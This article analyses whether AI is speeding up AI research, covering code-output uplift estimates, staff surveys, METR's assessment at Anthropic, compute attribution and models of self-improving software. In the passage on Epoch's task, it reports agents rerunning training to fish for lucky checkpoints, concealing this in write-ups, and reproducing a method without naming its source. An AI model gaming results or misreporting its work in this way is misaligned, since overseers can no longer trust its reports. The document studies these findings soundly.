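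The share of time spent coding matters much more than σ. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of the values colleagues found reasonable, and says a fuller analysis should vary it. At 30% the same formula gives an uplift of 1.9, and at 70% it gives 4.3.

### Longer and less useful code

These estimates treat every new line of code as equal to an old one. But AI may write more lines to do the same job, and METR's first trial gives a rough measure of how many more. Ten developers in the trial finished tasks both with and without AI, and they added about 1.83 times as many lines with it (plausible range 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing the eightfold rise in lines by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise in useful code and an uplift of about 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much of the recent growth in Anthropic's code output, because AI already wrote most of the company's code when output was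 only 2.5 times the old level.

AI may also speed up important code much less than routine code. Under that assumption, Kwa gets an uplift between 2.3 and 2.7. Also correcting for wordiness lowers the range to 1.8–2.1.

Researchers may also write code they don't really need. At METR, Kwa has seen people use AI to build a diagram of every dependency in a project, or to redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. The model partly accounts for this, since extra code is worth less and less when σ is low. But it assumes researchers spend their time on whatever helps research most, when some may write code because it has become easy and fun.

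The GitHub data suggest that this is a serious problem. Kwa's formula predicts that the 8.4-fold rise in lines among users of conversational assistants would let them get 2.9 times as much done, but their releases rose by a factor of only 1.2. Code submitted for review rose by 65%, and for that increase the formula gives 1.28, much closer to the actual result. Anthropic counts only merged code, which has passed a check, so its figure probably contains less waste than a count of all lines written. But that check is now largely automated, and code that takes little effort to produce can pass it without being worth much to research.

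Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with it. It could be too low, because Kwa assumes that AI doesn't help with planning experiments, reading or writing. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

### What staff surveys add

Anthropic also polled 130 of its researchers in March 2026. The median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower and cites METR's finding that developers overestimate their gains.

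METR has criticised another of Anthropic's surveys in more detail. In the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help show that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research and development. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

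Surveys can err in either direction. Developers in METR's trial overestimated how much AI helped them, while in the Risk Report METR worried that a weak survey might make AI seem less capable than it was. A larger sample would reduce random error but wouldn't correct a mistake that most respondents share.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour. This measure doesn't rely on opinions, and it shows how heavily the researchers use agents, but some of the effort it counts may produce nothing useful.

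### From uplift to the pace of AI research

Even researchers who get 2.8 times as much done don't make AI progress 2.8 times as fast, because their experiments still need chips. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 on labour and no change in computing power, the R&D speedup, the factor by which AI raises the pace of research progress, is

2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77

The next table combines this step with different assumptions about coding time and wordiness.

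| Share of time spent coding before AI | Uplift and R&D speedup, 8 times the code | Uplift and R&D speedup, 4.4 times the code |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 and 1.4 | 1.6 and 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.8 and 1.8 | 2.1 and 1.5 |
| 70% | 4.3 and 2.2 | 2.8 and 1.8 |

As Kwa notes, Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 safety report on Mythos Preview that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of the company's progress. If Greenblatt's weights are right, the staff's median poll answer of four times contradicts that statement, because it implies a speedup of about 2.1. Code output fits the statement better. In the first quarter of 2026, when the poll took place, engineers were merging 5.8 times as much code as before, which gives an uplift of 2.4 and a speedup of 1.6.

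Kwa says compute is tripling every year, which, with compute weighted at 0.45, makes research about 1.6 times as fast each year. A speedup of 1.77 from AI coding is therefore equivalent to about 14 months of compute growth at that rate.

### Whole research projects

In an uplift model, the amount of research grows when researchers have more code and more time. The model can't show whether AI can do the rest of a researcher's job, such as choosing questions and recognising dead ends.

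*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that were not yet public. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to GPUs. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for the conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

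The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. This surprised the project's collaborators. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The agents also proposed hypotheses similar to the authors' first ideas.

They then gave up on those ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats to their claims instead of trying a different approach, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software had nearly all the same faults. The test covers only two papers, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work, but the AI reviewers had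 raised many of the same objections.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a numerically scored task set by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Agents had to invent a way to improve a model after its main training. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither of the two models tested had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments.

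GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over an existing method, apparently by copying earlier techniques it had access to. Its version also slowed training, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance variation would make their methods look better, and they largely concealed this in their write-ups. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Someone therefore has to check such results before using them, which takes up some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

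Newer models did better, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so implementing an idea was difficult too, not just coming up with one.

Anthropic has reported a much better result on an open problem in AI safety, how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. The agents also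 only had to beat a week's work by two people, while Epoch required a result as good as a published innovation.

Anthropic has tested research judgement separately. It selected 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher was about to go off course, and had Claude models suggest the next step. Another Claude model, given the outcome of the session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

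Newer models are already fairly good at ordinary office work at a research organisation. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave them some of Epoch's regular tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. In November 2026, METR concluded that models' abilities in AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

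The more often AI progress requires good judgement, the more weak judgement holds it back. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the leading companies' work is open-ended research and how much is steady improvement of a known score. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental and that setting directions makes up less than a tenth of the work. If setting directions made up 5% and AI did the rest instantly, Amdahl's law would allow a twentyfold speedup. But the law treats the parts of a job as independent, and in research a bad choice of direction can make the rest of the work worthless. Both of Kirgis's agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and then spent more than five days on what was left.

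## Whether AI caused the faster AI progress of 2026

Tests of single tasks and projects can't show how fast a whole company is improving its models. METR tried to measure this speed directly by spending eleven weeks at Anthropic in the late summer and autumn of 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 5 November 2026) estimates that the company's progress was about twice as fast as before and attributes most of the increase to AI.

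Some readers soon added the prediction that the speedup will compound. These three claims need different evidence. Benchmark scores can show that progress sped up. To identify AI as the cause, METR also had to consider what else changed at Anthropic over the same months, such as hiring and computing power. The speedup will compound only if better models keep speeding up research faster than the research gets harder.

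### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

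The data included scores for models that Anthropic hasn't released. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR didn't ask to try these models itself, but it could use the date each one became available to most employees. This put released and unreleased models on one timeline, which matters because a model can speed up research inside the company months before its public release, or without ever being released.

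Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It cut important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this information because it could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check.

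METR also disclosed two possible sources of bias. It could lose future access to AI companies by criticising redactions, and one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. But it isn't obvious which result Anthropic would have preferred. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was urging the whole industry to slow down.

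### What "twice as fast" measures

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and METR used Anthropic's own version of it. The method resembles marking pupils who have sat different exams. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. Two models can therefore be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests.

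If a = 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Each additional unit of ability raises the score, first to 73%, then to 88%, 95% and 98%. Near the top, an error of one or two percentage points in the score changes the estimated ability a lot. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so ability is hardest to estimate for Anthropic's newest models, which matter most for detecting an acceleration.

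| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval of the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes mainly from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. They can lead to such different results because ability has no natural unit. Multiplying the whole scale by ten would leave the ratio between two rates unchanged, but stretching only the upper end would make recent progress look faster. Chalmers had raised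 the same problem about measures of intelligence.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, which would make the later rise look too large and favour 1.4. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison with them misleading and favour 1.9.

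Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. If its normal pace was 20% higher than the pace METR used for comparison, the speedup falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.

A single jump can also look like a faster trend. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored far above its predecessors. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Anthropic might have used an unusual amount of compute to train it, in which case progress would slow again once compute returned to its trend. METR has since ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could still be read as showing one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding the newer internal models makes that reading much harder to defend and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

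All of these figures concern clearly specified tasks whose results a computer or a person can grade. Companies can improve their models at such tasks without improving them as much at everything else, especially if they use the same benchmarks to choose what to work on. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised this possibility for Anthropic's internal tests. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were much better at engineering than at open-ended research. METR considers the link between its index and broader ability uncertain.

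There is less evidence about other companies. Kinniment and colleagues tested only public models, so their results don't show how fast any one laboratory is working. METR and Redwood Research also spent three weeks at OpenAI in 2026, but they were there to test how the company monitors its AI agents.

Industry totals can also mislead, because they can grow faster even when no individual company does. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and the total sped up largely because Anthropic made up more of it. The best available AI model could likewise seem to improve faster simply because a quickly improving company had overtaken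 a slower one.

Progress at Anthropic on well-specified tasks therefore probably sped up, but the public data are compatible with anything from a slight increase to almost a tripling.

### How much of the speedup METR attributes to AI

METR believes that factors other than AI probably played a large role in the speedup in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had let them try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

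AI's contribution depends as much on the size of the speedup as on AI's share of it. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI adds 72% of the old pace and everything else adds 18%. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same share means AI adds 32%. Even if the 80% is right, an estimate of AI's contribution could still be off by more than a factor of two.

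The answer also matters under Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets this threshold if overall progress is twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its public Risk Report of August 2026 that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in this assessment, partly because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

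The private version of that report put the central estimate closer to the threshold, at just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of July posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's estimate of 1.9 doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the policy's threshold, because they use different baselines. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much, while METR's is the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a slow stretch.

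### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that it has sped them up about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see its redacted evidence. Her estimate takes three steps.

The first step separates better software from bigger training runs. AI researchers often measure progress by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. Since METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, software has to provide the whole speedup. Let s be the share of past progress that came from software, and k the factor by which software progress has to speed up. Doubling the overall pace then requires

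(1 − s) + s × k = 2

k = 1 + 1/s

If software provided half of past progress, k is 3, and if it provided two thirds, k is 2.5. Cotra also gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

This step assumes that scores on the index rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. It also needs a good estimate of s, which nobody has. According to Epoch AI, relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change certain estimates of software progress by almost a factor of ten. Much of that progress may come from better training data, which a company can buy without its researchers working any faster.

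The second step goes from software progress to labour. Cotra uses the Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights on labour and experiment compute. Labour then has to rise by the square of k, or between 4 and 9 times. The result depends heavily on the weights:

| Weight on labour | Uplift needed for software progress 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
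| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gives a CES formula for this. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 and equal weights, no uplift would be enough unless the company also had more compute for experiments.

The third step accounts for research getting harder. Before AI helped much, Anthropic kept its pace by adding people and chips every year to make up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements. At twice the pace, researchers use up the easier ideas twice as fast, but the number of people and chips still grows at the old rate, so AI has to make up for a gap that keeps growing.

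Suppose that more staff and chips raise research effort by a factor of 1.6 a year, just enough to keep software progress steady as research gets harder. If progress is twice as fast, difficulty rises as much in one year as it would have in two, by a factor of 1.6², or 2.56. To keep up that pace, research effort after a year has to be 2 × 2.56, or 5.12, times its starting level. Staff and chips provide a factor of 1.6, so AI has to provide a factor of 3.2. With equal weights on staff and chips, that requires an uplift of 3.2², or about 10, compared with 4 at the start.

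Cotra therefore raises the estimate from between 4 and 9 to "maybe" 10 after several months of faster progress, and stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower. Like Greenblatt, Cotra means that existing researchers would work ten times as fast at everything, not that there would be ten times as many researchers.

In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, Anthropic's staff gave a similar estimate, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. METR treats this as very loose evidence, and developers in its 2025 trial had thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down. Earlier in 2026, Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that even a fourfold uplift was very unlikely at that time.

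Estimates from code output are much lower. Kwa (2026) put the uplift at about 2.5 in the second quarter. Under Cotra's first two assumptions, with software providing half of past progress, that would make overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Uplift may have risen a lot by October, and Kwa's main estimate counted only coding. But overall progress may not have doubled, or something besides researchers' speed may have helped to double it.

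### Compute for experiments

More computing power for experiments could be that other factor. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company also uses compute for research. Denain and Wu distinguish the final training run, which produces the model a company releases, from the exploration that precedes it. Exploration includes running experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data and training models that the company never releases.

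Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this kind of compute probably grew because of AI. If researchers can suddenly test several times as many ideas, the company has a strong reason to give them several times as many chips. Suppose AI multiplies labour by K and the company multiplies research compute by K as well. With Greenblatt's weights, software progress speeds up by

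K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of this speedup and compute for 45%. If METR's 80% is split the same way, AI accounts for 44%, research compute for 36%, and other causes for the remaining 20%. Tadepalli concludes that limiting research compute would be an effective form of regulation.

Logarithms are needed because the two inputs multiply each other. If labour and compute have equal weights and both double, the pace doubles too. If only one of them doubles, the pace rises to 1.41 times its starting level, so removing either increase removes 59% of the gain. Those two shares add up to 118%. The logarithmic shares add up to 100%, but they are a convention for dividing credit and don't show what would have happened without AI.

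Even if Tadepalli's model is right, AI could have caused the entire 80%, partly through Anthropic's spending decisions. If Anthropic added the chips because AI had made researchers faster, then without AI it would have had neither the faster researchers nor the extra chips. Tadepalli's split is more useful for predicting what would happen if the company couldn't get more chips.

The answer also depends on how much research compute Anthropic added. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, points to the assumption that each extra unit of compute costs the same as the last. If it costs more, because the company has to take chips away from customers or training, a sensible company adds less. For AI to receive 80% of the combined credit for labour and compute, research compute would have to rise only as K^0.31. If the uplift, K, is fourfold,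 that would be 1.5 times the chips rather than four times.

Tadepalli considers such a weak response unlikely over a whole year. The interviews offer some support, since the same summary quotes a researcher who felt limited by ideas and compute but no longer by code. However, Anthropic was already adding chips quickly before October 2025, so added chips can explain an acceleration only if their growth exceeded the old trend. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* tracks the company's total spending, which also pays for serving customers, so it can't show how much went to experiments.

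If research compute did keep up with uplift, Cotra's second step would no longer require labour to rise by the square of the software speedup, because the extra compute would also contribute to it. An initial uplift of 2 to 3 would be enough, which is close to Kwa's estimate. The same benchmark scores could therefore come from researchers who are three times as fast and have many more chips, or from much faster researchers with few extra chips.

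Figures on the split of compute would help distinguish these cases. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how the company allocates compute and how much of its research AI performs. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and improving capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. To be useful for Tadepalli's argument, the figures would have to go back to before October 2025 and separate experiments from final training runs.

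### Whether the speedup will compound

Cotra writes that if better models keep raising uplift and greater uplift keeps producing better models, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's data don't establish this, because they cover only one change of pace over about twelve months, which could be the start of a continuing acceleration or a single shift to a faster, steady pace. The rise in the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 when newer models were included is slight evidence of continuing acceleration, but both figures lie inside the confidence interval.

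Even the steady pace would require uplift to keep growing. If uplift stayed at its October level, research would keep getting harder at the faster rate until progress slowed to its old pace. AI capability would end up at a higher level, but its growth rate would not change lastingly. For progress to keep accelerating, uplift would have to grow faster still.

METR's account of the causes suggests that AI's contribution grew. Other factors played a large role in late 2025, but by October 2026 AI accounted for most of a continuing speedup. This is the assessment's best sign that uplift was increasing, though it rests largely on redacted evidence. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Researchers told METR about "signs of life" that suggested such contributions might come soon.

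*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR looked, because Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too. Earlier forecasts, however, are a reason to be careful not to underestimate the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's findings, already put the speedup at 1.5 times or more.

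One reason the speedup might not compound for long is that, in Tadepalli's model, software progress keeps pace with uplift only if research compute grows in the same proportion. Anthropic's total compute spending has already risen about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Another year at that rate would bring it to about $160 billion. If the company can't add chips any faster, each further doubling of uplift would raise the pace of software progress by only about 46%.

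## How strong feedback must be for progress to accelerate

Better AI adds to the effort on AI research, but each improvement also uses up one of the easier ideas. Progress accelerates only if the first effect outweighs the second. Economists compare the two using the returns to research, r, which is the number of times research output doubles when cumulative research input doubles once.

### The threshold for a single loop

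Write S for the quality of AI software, measured by how much research a given set of chips can do when running it, and I for research input, the total effort of the researchers. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of S = θ × I^λ × S^(−β)

The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, while lower values mean they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

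While people do the research, I depends on hiring. If AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, so I rises in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to

S^λ × S^(−β) = S^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if r = λ/β is greater than 1 and slows down if r is less than 1. Epoch AI calls these outcomes "foom" and "fizzle", terms it borrows from Ajeya Cotra.

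The faster S grows, the less time it takes to double, so each doubling takes

2^(β − λ) = 2^(λ(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. With λ = 1 and r = 0.5, the exponent is 1 and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. With r = 1.2, the exponent is −1/6 and each takes about 0.89 times as long. The table shows what this means for ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, if the first takes three months.

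| Returns to research, r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times as long | 4,500 years |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 256 years |
| 0.83 | 1.15 times | 5 years |
| 1 | the same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 1.6 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 8 months |

At r = 1.2, the doubling times shrink steadily, and an infinite number of them add up to only about nine times the first. In theory, the software becomes infinitely good in a little over two years, much like the chips in Yudkowsky's thought experiment. Real software has limits, and Ord shows that such growth would also require the cycle time to shrink rapidly towards zero.

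### Returns to research and loop gain

In one special case, r and loop gain are the same number. With λ = 1, the quality that researchers reach when they start from almost nothing is proportional to

(total research)^r

Suppose a company wrote every version of its software from scratch and always took the same length of time. A version that was 1% better would do 1% more research in that time, making the next version r% better. At r = 0.5, a one-off 10% improvement that carried over into every later version would grow to about 20% and then stop.

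Real researchers start from the software they already have, so with r at 0.5, progress slows but never stops. If λ is 1, the software improves by the same absolute amount every month, so its percentage growth rate falls.

Yudkowsky's windfall test gives a similar result. Suppose a company with fully automated research finds a way to skip six months of progress. It stays six months ahead of its old schedule from then on, whatever the value of r. If r is below 1, six months of progress adds a smaller and smaller percentage, so the advantage fades, whereas it grows if r is above 1.

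In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) builds a more general model around this test. Its "reproduction number" is the boost that a small improvement gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Only the part of the boost that survives testing, review and the training of the next model counts. If AI does all the research and none of the boost is lost in these steps, the reproduction number equals r.

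In Burtsev's basic model, money and staff don't affect the feedback threshold. Doubling the research budget speeds up progress but also uses up the easy ideas faster, and the two effects on the threshold cancel. A well-funded company can therefore progress very quickly with weak feedback, and a company whose feedback has just crossed the threshold may not visibly accelerate yet.

### Estimates from past research

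When progress has been steady for a long time, research input must have grown just fast enough to make up for the rising difficulty. In the model, this means that λ times the growth rate of I equals β times the growth rate of S, and therefore

r = growth rate of S / growth rate of I

If software efficiency doubles every year while research effort doubles every two years, r is 2.

Epoch AI got its best data from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Stockfish's developers estimate how much each update adds to its Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength. Epoch converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have raised the rating as much. It measured research input by counting the tests developers ran on proposed changes.

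| Field | Estimate of r | Measure of research input |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 | Tests of proposed changes |
| Computer vision | Median above 1 | Authors of relevant papers |
| Reinforcement learning | Median above 1 | Authors of relevant papers |
| SAT solvers, which search for solutions to logical puzzles | Median above 1 | Authors of relevant papers |
| Linear programming, a method of planning within limits | Median above 1 | Authors of relevant papers |
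| Whole US economy | About 0.25 | – |

The Stockfish estimate is only slightly more than one standard error below the threshold, so r could well be above 1 even there. In the other four software fields, Epoch had only a single average growth rate, and none of the results is statistically significant. The computer vision data also measure how much computing power it takes to train a model, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a program needs. The threshold depends on how many AI researchers a company could run on its chips, which neither dataset measures.

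Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concentrates on language models. By one estimate, the efficiency of training them doubles every eight months, but this leaves out improvements made after the main training run. By another, the cost of running them halves every 3.6 months, but this includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settle on efficiency doubling about every six months for both training and running.

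With that figure, r is above 1 if research effort takes more than six months to double. Eth and Davidson measure effort by the number of human researchers and conclude that it has probably grown more slowly than efficiency. They therefore expect fully automated research to accelerate further, but they also draw on a study of algorithms in general, in which close to half of the families of algorithms had barely become more efficient in decades.

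Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, estimates that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It starts from the same kind of evidence, then adjusts for a fixed supply of chips and for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous. The paper estimates about a 60% chance that progress will accelerate, at least at first, once AI has taken over the research. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* estimates about a 50% chance of acceleration that software alone can sustain.

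The 60% follows almost entirely from the choice of range. Davidson and Houlden spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the chance that r exceeds 1 is

ln(3.6/1) / ln(3.6/0.4) ≈ 0.58

If they had put the lower end at 0.2 instead of 0.4, the chance would have been 44%.

### Why the data can't place r above or below 1

Researchers disagree about both growth rates in the formula for r. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast AI software becomes more efficient, ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. They also cite estimates that leading companies' staff has grown two- to threefold a year. Combining these figures gives the following values of r.

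| Yearly growth in software efficiency | r if research effort doubles every year | r if it triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (main training run, small models) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (main training run, largest models) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (main training run, all models) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

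The extremes are close to the ends of Davidson and Houlden's range. All these values come from a period when companies were adding both chips and people. If the number of chips stops growing, only labour's part of the effort can still grow. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour, an r of 1.6 would then fall to about 0.9.

More careful counting would help only so much, because it's unclear which research to count. Computer vision researchers draw on ideas from other fields, and staff at AI companies draw on academic research. If this outside research grew more slowly than the research economists counted, total effort grew less than they think and r is higher than their estimate. For output, economists often know only the average improvement over several years, so they have to assume progress was steady.

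Even a precise value for the past might not apply to automated research. Jones designed his model for whole economies, in which research grows by a few per cent a year. Davidson and Houlden use it for a company that replaces each researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, multiplying its research labour by 900. The model sets no firm limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, even though some experiments must wait for the results of others.

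Experiments could answer some of these questions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, then compare the teams' progress. This would be expensive with human researchers, so they suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

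Such trials would mainly measure λ and how well labour can replace compute. They wouldn't measure β, because ideas don't become noticeably harder to find during a short trial. Researchers could study β by giving similar teams the same budget but different starting points, such as the training methods of 2022 and those of 2026, and comparing the percentage improvements they find. The easiest improvements to the 2026 methods would already have been made. But only a few companies could afford to repeat the test on full-size models.

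Researchers could also estimate how much past progress came from better data by training models with old methods on new data and with new methods on old data. If most of the gain came from data, growth in the number of researchers would be a poor measure of the effort that produced it.

### The 15% test

Cunningham and colleagues avoid waiting for full automation by asking how strong the feedback is while people and AI work together. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies r by two other elasticities:

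r × (research effort gained from better AI) × (AI capability gained from better software) > 1

One analysis measures capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch's data, multiplying effective compute by e (about 2.7) adds roughly 6.5 points, so each point requires software that is about 15% (1/6.5) more efficient. The analysis assumes that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, which puts r, the ratio of their growth rates, at 1. At that value, each 15% gain in efficiency makes further gains about 15% harder to find, so each new point has to raise research effort by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself.

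Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. It would have passed the test only if switching to it had made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

For a rough estimate of the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. They take the fourfold uplift from Anthropic's staff survey as the gain over those 16 points:

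4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

That is about 9% per point, a little over half of what the test requires. The true figure was probably lower, because staff tend to overestimate how much a model helps them and a better model doesn't supply extra computing power. The staff were also describing Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8.

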